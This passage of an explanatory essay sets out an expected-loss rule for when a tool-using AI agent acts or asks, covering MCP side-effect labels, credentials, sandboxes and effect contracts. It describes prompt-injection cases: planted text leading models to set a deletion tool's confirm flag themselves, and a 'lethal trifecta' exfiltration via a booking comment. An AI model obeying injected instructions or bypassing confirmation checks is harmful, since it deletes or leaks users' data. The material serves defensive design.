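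The rule so far assumes that asking always prevents the loss. If the user notices an unwanted change only a fraction d of the time, the agent should act without asking when p × d × L < c. For example, if a tired receptionist catches only half of the bad calls, the break-even loss rises from 17c to 33c. It rises because asking is less likely to prevent the loss, even though the call is as risky as before.

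Some confirmation steps never involve a person. Yao and colleagues tested a deletion tool that runs only if the model sets a `confirm` flag. Planted text contained an instruction to delete an extra note but didn't mention the flag. In 127 of 169 attempts, the models set the flag themselves and the note was deleted.

Agents also seem to do better when they weigh each question's expected gain against the effort it demands of the user than when they use a fixed confidence threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in four domains, including flight booking, and found that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. However, their agents asked about unclear requests, not side effects.

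### Five premises

An average such as 6% applies to a particular call only if five things are true:

1. The declaration's meaning covers the harm in question.
2. Providers mostly keep to it.
3. The exceptions are not concentrated where harm is greatest.
4. The provider has no reason to lie.
5. The agent reads the declaration correctly.

A read-only mark rules out changes to data, but not disclosure, charges or heavy load. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* describes a tool for converting local PDF files to text that uploads them to an outside service. A read-only mark on this tool would be accurate but would not reveal the upload. An agent can still use the mark to rule out deletions, as long as it estimates the other harms separately, for example from a price list or from where the data goes.

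The same study used an automated checker to compare 17,030 tool descriptions with their code, and the checker flagged 11.2% as mismatches. If it makes mistakes as often as it did in a test on 400 real tools, the true share is nearer 8%. Most of the mismatches concern what the tool is for. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in about a quarter of them, or 2.8% of all the tools. These side effects include data leaks and heavy resource use as well as changes to stored data. Error rates of a few percent are low enough for an agent to act without asking when a mistake would do little harm.

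**Severity.** Rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss. If one unwanted change in 100 costs the hotel $20,000 and the rest cost $5, the average is about $205. At a p of 6%, the expected loss is then $12.30, which is 25 times the cost of asking. Some of the mismatches in the study could be very expensive. According to its description, one tool shows a confirmation prompt before it submits an order to an exchange, but it submits the order without one. Another is described as running database queries "safely", but it runs any command it receives and saves the changes.

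Nobody seems to have measured whether powerful tools have more false labels than weak ones. But an agent can often tell how much damage a tool could do from the inputs it accepts. A tool that accepts any SQL command can delete everything, regardless of its description, so the agent should use a large L for it.

An agent can reasonably rely on a tool's declared side effects when a false declaration would hurt the provider, as it would a company's own IT department. Attackers have a reason to make false declarations. Ordinary companies also have some reason to, though a weaker one, because customers may prefer tools that run without asking permission.

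*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, does not depend on the motive behind a declaration for its own tools. It uses the permissions a tool holds to compute how far the tool's effects can be undone. A tool may be declared less reversible than this, but the system refuses to start if a tool is declared more reversible.

Even a true and complete label fails if the model misjudges it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found them overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. An agent that estimates p at 2% when it is 6% won't ask until the possible loss from acting is 50 times the loss from asking. The models also differed greatly in when they asked. Two acted on their own at an accuracy of about 54%, while four were still more likely to ask than act at 90% accuracy.

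The models made better decisions when told that an error was four times as bad as asking a question, especially when they could reason first. The share of correct decisions to act or ask rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. These are small models, and current frontier models may do better. Still, the client can apply the rule in ordinary code, using weights the user has set for errors and questions, and then the model's judgment matters less.

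An agent that is worse at interpreting declarations should also ask more often, even about the same call. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates this tradeoff for a robot that has to choose a repair. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

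### Combining method, name, description and scope

The agent first needs a prior probability that a call will write to an outside system, and an estimate based on older experience may be too low. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that Stein analyzed 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage. A read-only mark with a likelihood ratio of 1/16 leaves a 2% chance of a write if the prior is 27%, and a 10% chance if it is 65%.

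Each further signal then changes the odds, but only by what it adds to the signals before it. Suppose that half of a provider's operations write. For 4% of these writes, the developer wrongly believes that the operation only reads, so the method, the name and the description all suggest a read. For the other writes, each signal suggests a read 5% of the time through separate slips. For operations that really do only read, each signal suggests a read 80% of the time. The chance that all three suggest a read is then:

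- for a write, 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05³, or about 4%
- for a read, 0.8³, or about 51%

Almost all of the 4% comes from the developer's one false belief. An agent that multiplies the three likelihood ratios as if they were independent misses this:

| Evidence used | Chance of a write | Loss at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10% | 10 times the cost of asking |
| Three signals, combined correctly | 7% | 14 times |
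| Three signals, treated as independent | 0.13% | 750 times |

Errors repeat within real servers. Among servers with more than one faulty description, 66% of the faulty tools had their server's most common type of fault. That figure is somewhat inflated, because when a server has two faulty tools, at least one always counts, even if their faults differ. Still, shared templates and habits would produce such a pattern.

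A signal from a different source adds more than a second label by the same developer. Of the usual four signals, the permission scope may be the best, because an administrator may have set it and the server may check it. An independent test or a log of what earlier calls changed would also add more than a second label.

### When signals conflict

Some apparent conflicts, such as Adobe's use of POST for a bulk deletion, don't matter to an agent, because both signals suggest a write.

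In `GET /bookings/purge`, the GET method indicates a read, but the name suggests deletion. The agent should believe the name, because developers have little reason to call a lookup `purge`. A warning deserves less weight when it is only a default, such as POST on `findBookings` or a missing hint. In those cases, the agent can rely on a clear name and description if the possible loss is small.

Before asking the user, the agent can look for evidence that is easier to get, such as fuller documentation or a dry run. If the loss could be large and nobody is there to answer, it should not make the call. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI refused every deletion when it ran without a user.

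*CATWAY* (2026), a decision method for robots, lets a robot act on a command, ask about it, or refuse it. The method weights unsafe errors so heavily that, if a command can only be clear or unsafe, the robot acts only when the chance of the command being unsafe is below 1 in 19, or about 5%.

### Enforcement

Enforcement can make p low enough for costly calls, which labels can't do, but each mechanism leaves something open:

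| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only credential | all writes through that account | disclosure, and writes through other credentials |
| Read-only database transaction | changes to the database's stored data | effects outside the database, and a later transaction that allows writes |
| Cloud permission levels | actions that need a permission the agent lacks | "read" permissions that return passwords |
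| Sandbox | changes outside the sandbox | damage inside it, and anything its network access allows |
| GitHub's read-only mode | the GitHub tools that write | writes by another route, such as a command line with its own login |

Cloud permission levels depend partly on a declaration. Amazon, for example, sorts its cloud permissions into levels such as list, read and write, and an administrator who grants only the read level trusts that sorting. But the cloud refuses every call that needs a permission the agent doesn't have.

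About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol. Many of the others presumably want their agents to edit code and open issues. These users could give the agent a read-only credential for exploring and require approval before it gets one that can write. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement, in which the user first authorizes limited exploration and the agent then requests any further access its plan needs.

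A credential can also be broader than the permission it stands for. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob. They state the condition that this breaks as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. The policy must permit every effect the controls allow, a condition the PocketOS token did not meet.

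Checking each credential separately can also miss a shared limit. If an agent that may buy one item hands the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, each can stay within its own limit while together they buy two.

### Harmless reads in combination

A call that changes nothing, such as the mailbox search described earlier, can still be a step in stealing data. The danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with instructions hidden in a calendar event, a tool that read the calendar, and another that ran code on the user's computer.

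At the hotel, a guest could write instructions in a booking's comment field. An agent that reads the comment might look up other guests' passport numbers and then fetch a web page whose address contains them. All three steps can be GET requests that change no stored data except logs, but the guest can read the passport numbers in the web server's log.

The loss L from a read therefore depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. A client can track this and, once a tool has returned outside content, require approval for any call that could send data out, including a plain web fetch.

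### Effect contracts

Several recent proposals would replace a one-word label with a fuller description, which Zhou and Zhang call an effect contract. It would list the resources an operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. An enforcement program could compare the list with the user's policy before each call. If the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, the program blocks useful work, and if it omits effects the tool can produce, unauthorized calls get through. A tool may also start forwarding data to a new service without changing its name or inputs, so someone has to compare contracts between versions.

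In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov want contracts to cover retries, cancellation and conflicts with other users. They found that MCP's four hints can't fully express any of the eight capabilities their catalogue of failures calls for. They also propose distinguishing properties that are established, assumed or unknown. This distinction would fit the decision rule well, because an agent could set p very low for an established property, to a measured error rate for an assumed one, and to its prior for an unknown one.

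*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a simpler scheme that a company already uses for 85 tools. Each tool has one of three modes: read, write, or "commit" for effects that are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area. It also has a risk level, which the system adjusts for each call. For instance, the level rises by one step if the call affects more than ten records, and by another if nobody can undo it. At "high", the call waits for approval. A fixed label can't reflect that deleting a thousand bookings has a very different L from deleting one. Over four weeks, 23 of 1,247 calls that changed data (1.8%) triggered a needless escalation. This figure doesn't include risky calls that went ahead.

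A contract can be as short as the declarations that Kovalenko and Redchych wrote for EffectWorld. *Contract2Tool* (2026) proposes generating contracts automatically from the available evidence about a tool, including what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is.

A contract is only a claim until something checks it against the tool. Programmers have had methods for this for decades, but *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that researchers working on agents mostly trust the contract and check the agent's behavior against it, rather than checking the tool's code. *ETAS* builds some checking into a programming language, whose compiler can verify that a program requests approval before an effect. The same contract applies whether the program makes the change or only does a dry run.

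*EvoUndo* (2026), a system for agents that modify their own software, compares the state before and after each change and rejects any effect missing from the contract. In testing, it caught every omission in 300 deliberately incomplete contracts and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. But it tracks only the state it was built to model, so it could miss a message sent over the network.

No checker can correctly determine in advance, for every possible tool, whether it will perform a forbidden action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves this with a tool that runs another program and performs a forbidden action once that program finishes. A checker that was always right could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions as the tool attempts them avoids this problem because it doesn't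 have to predict what the tool will do. It works only if all of the tool's actions go through the monitor.
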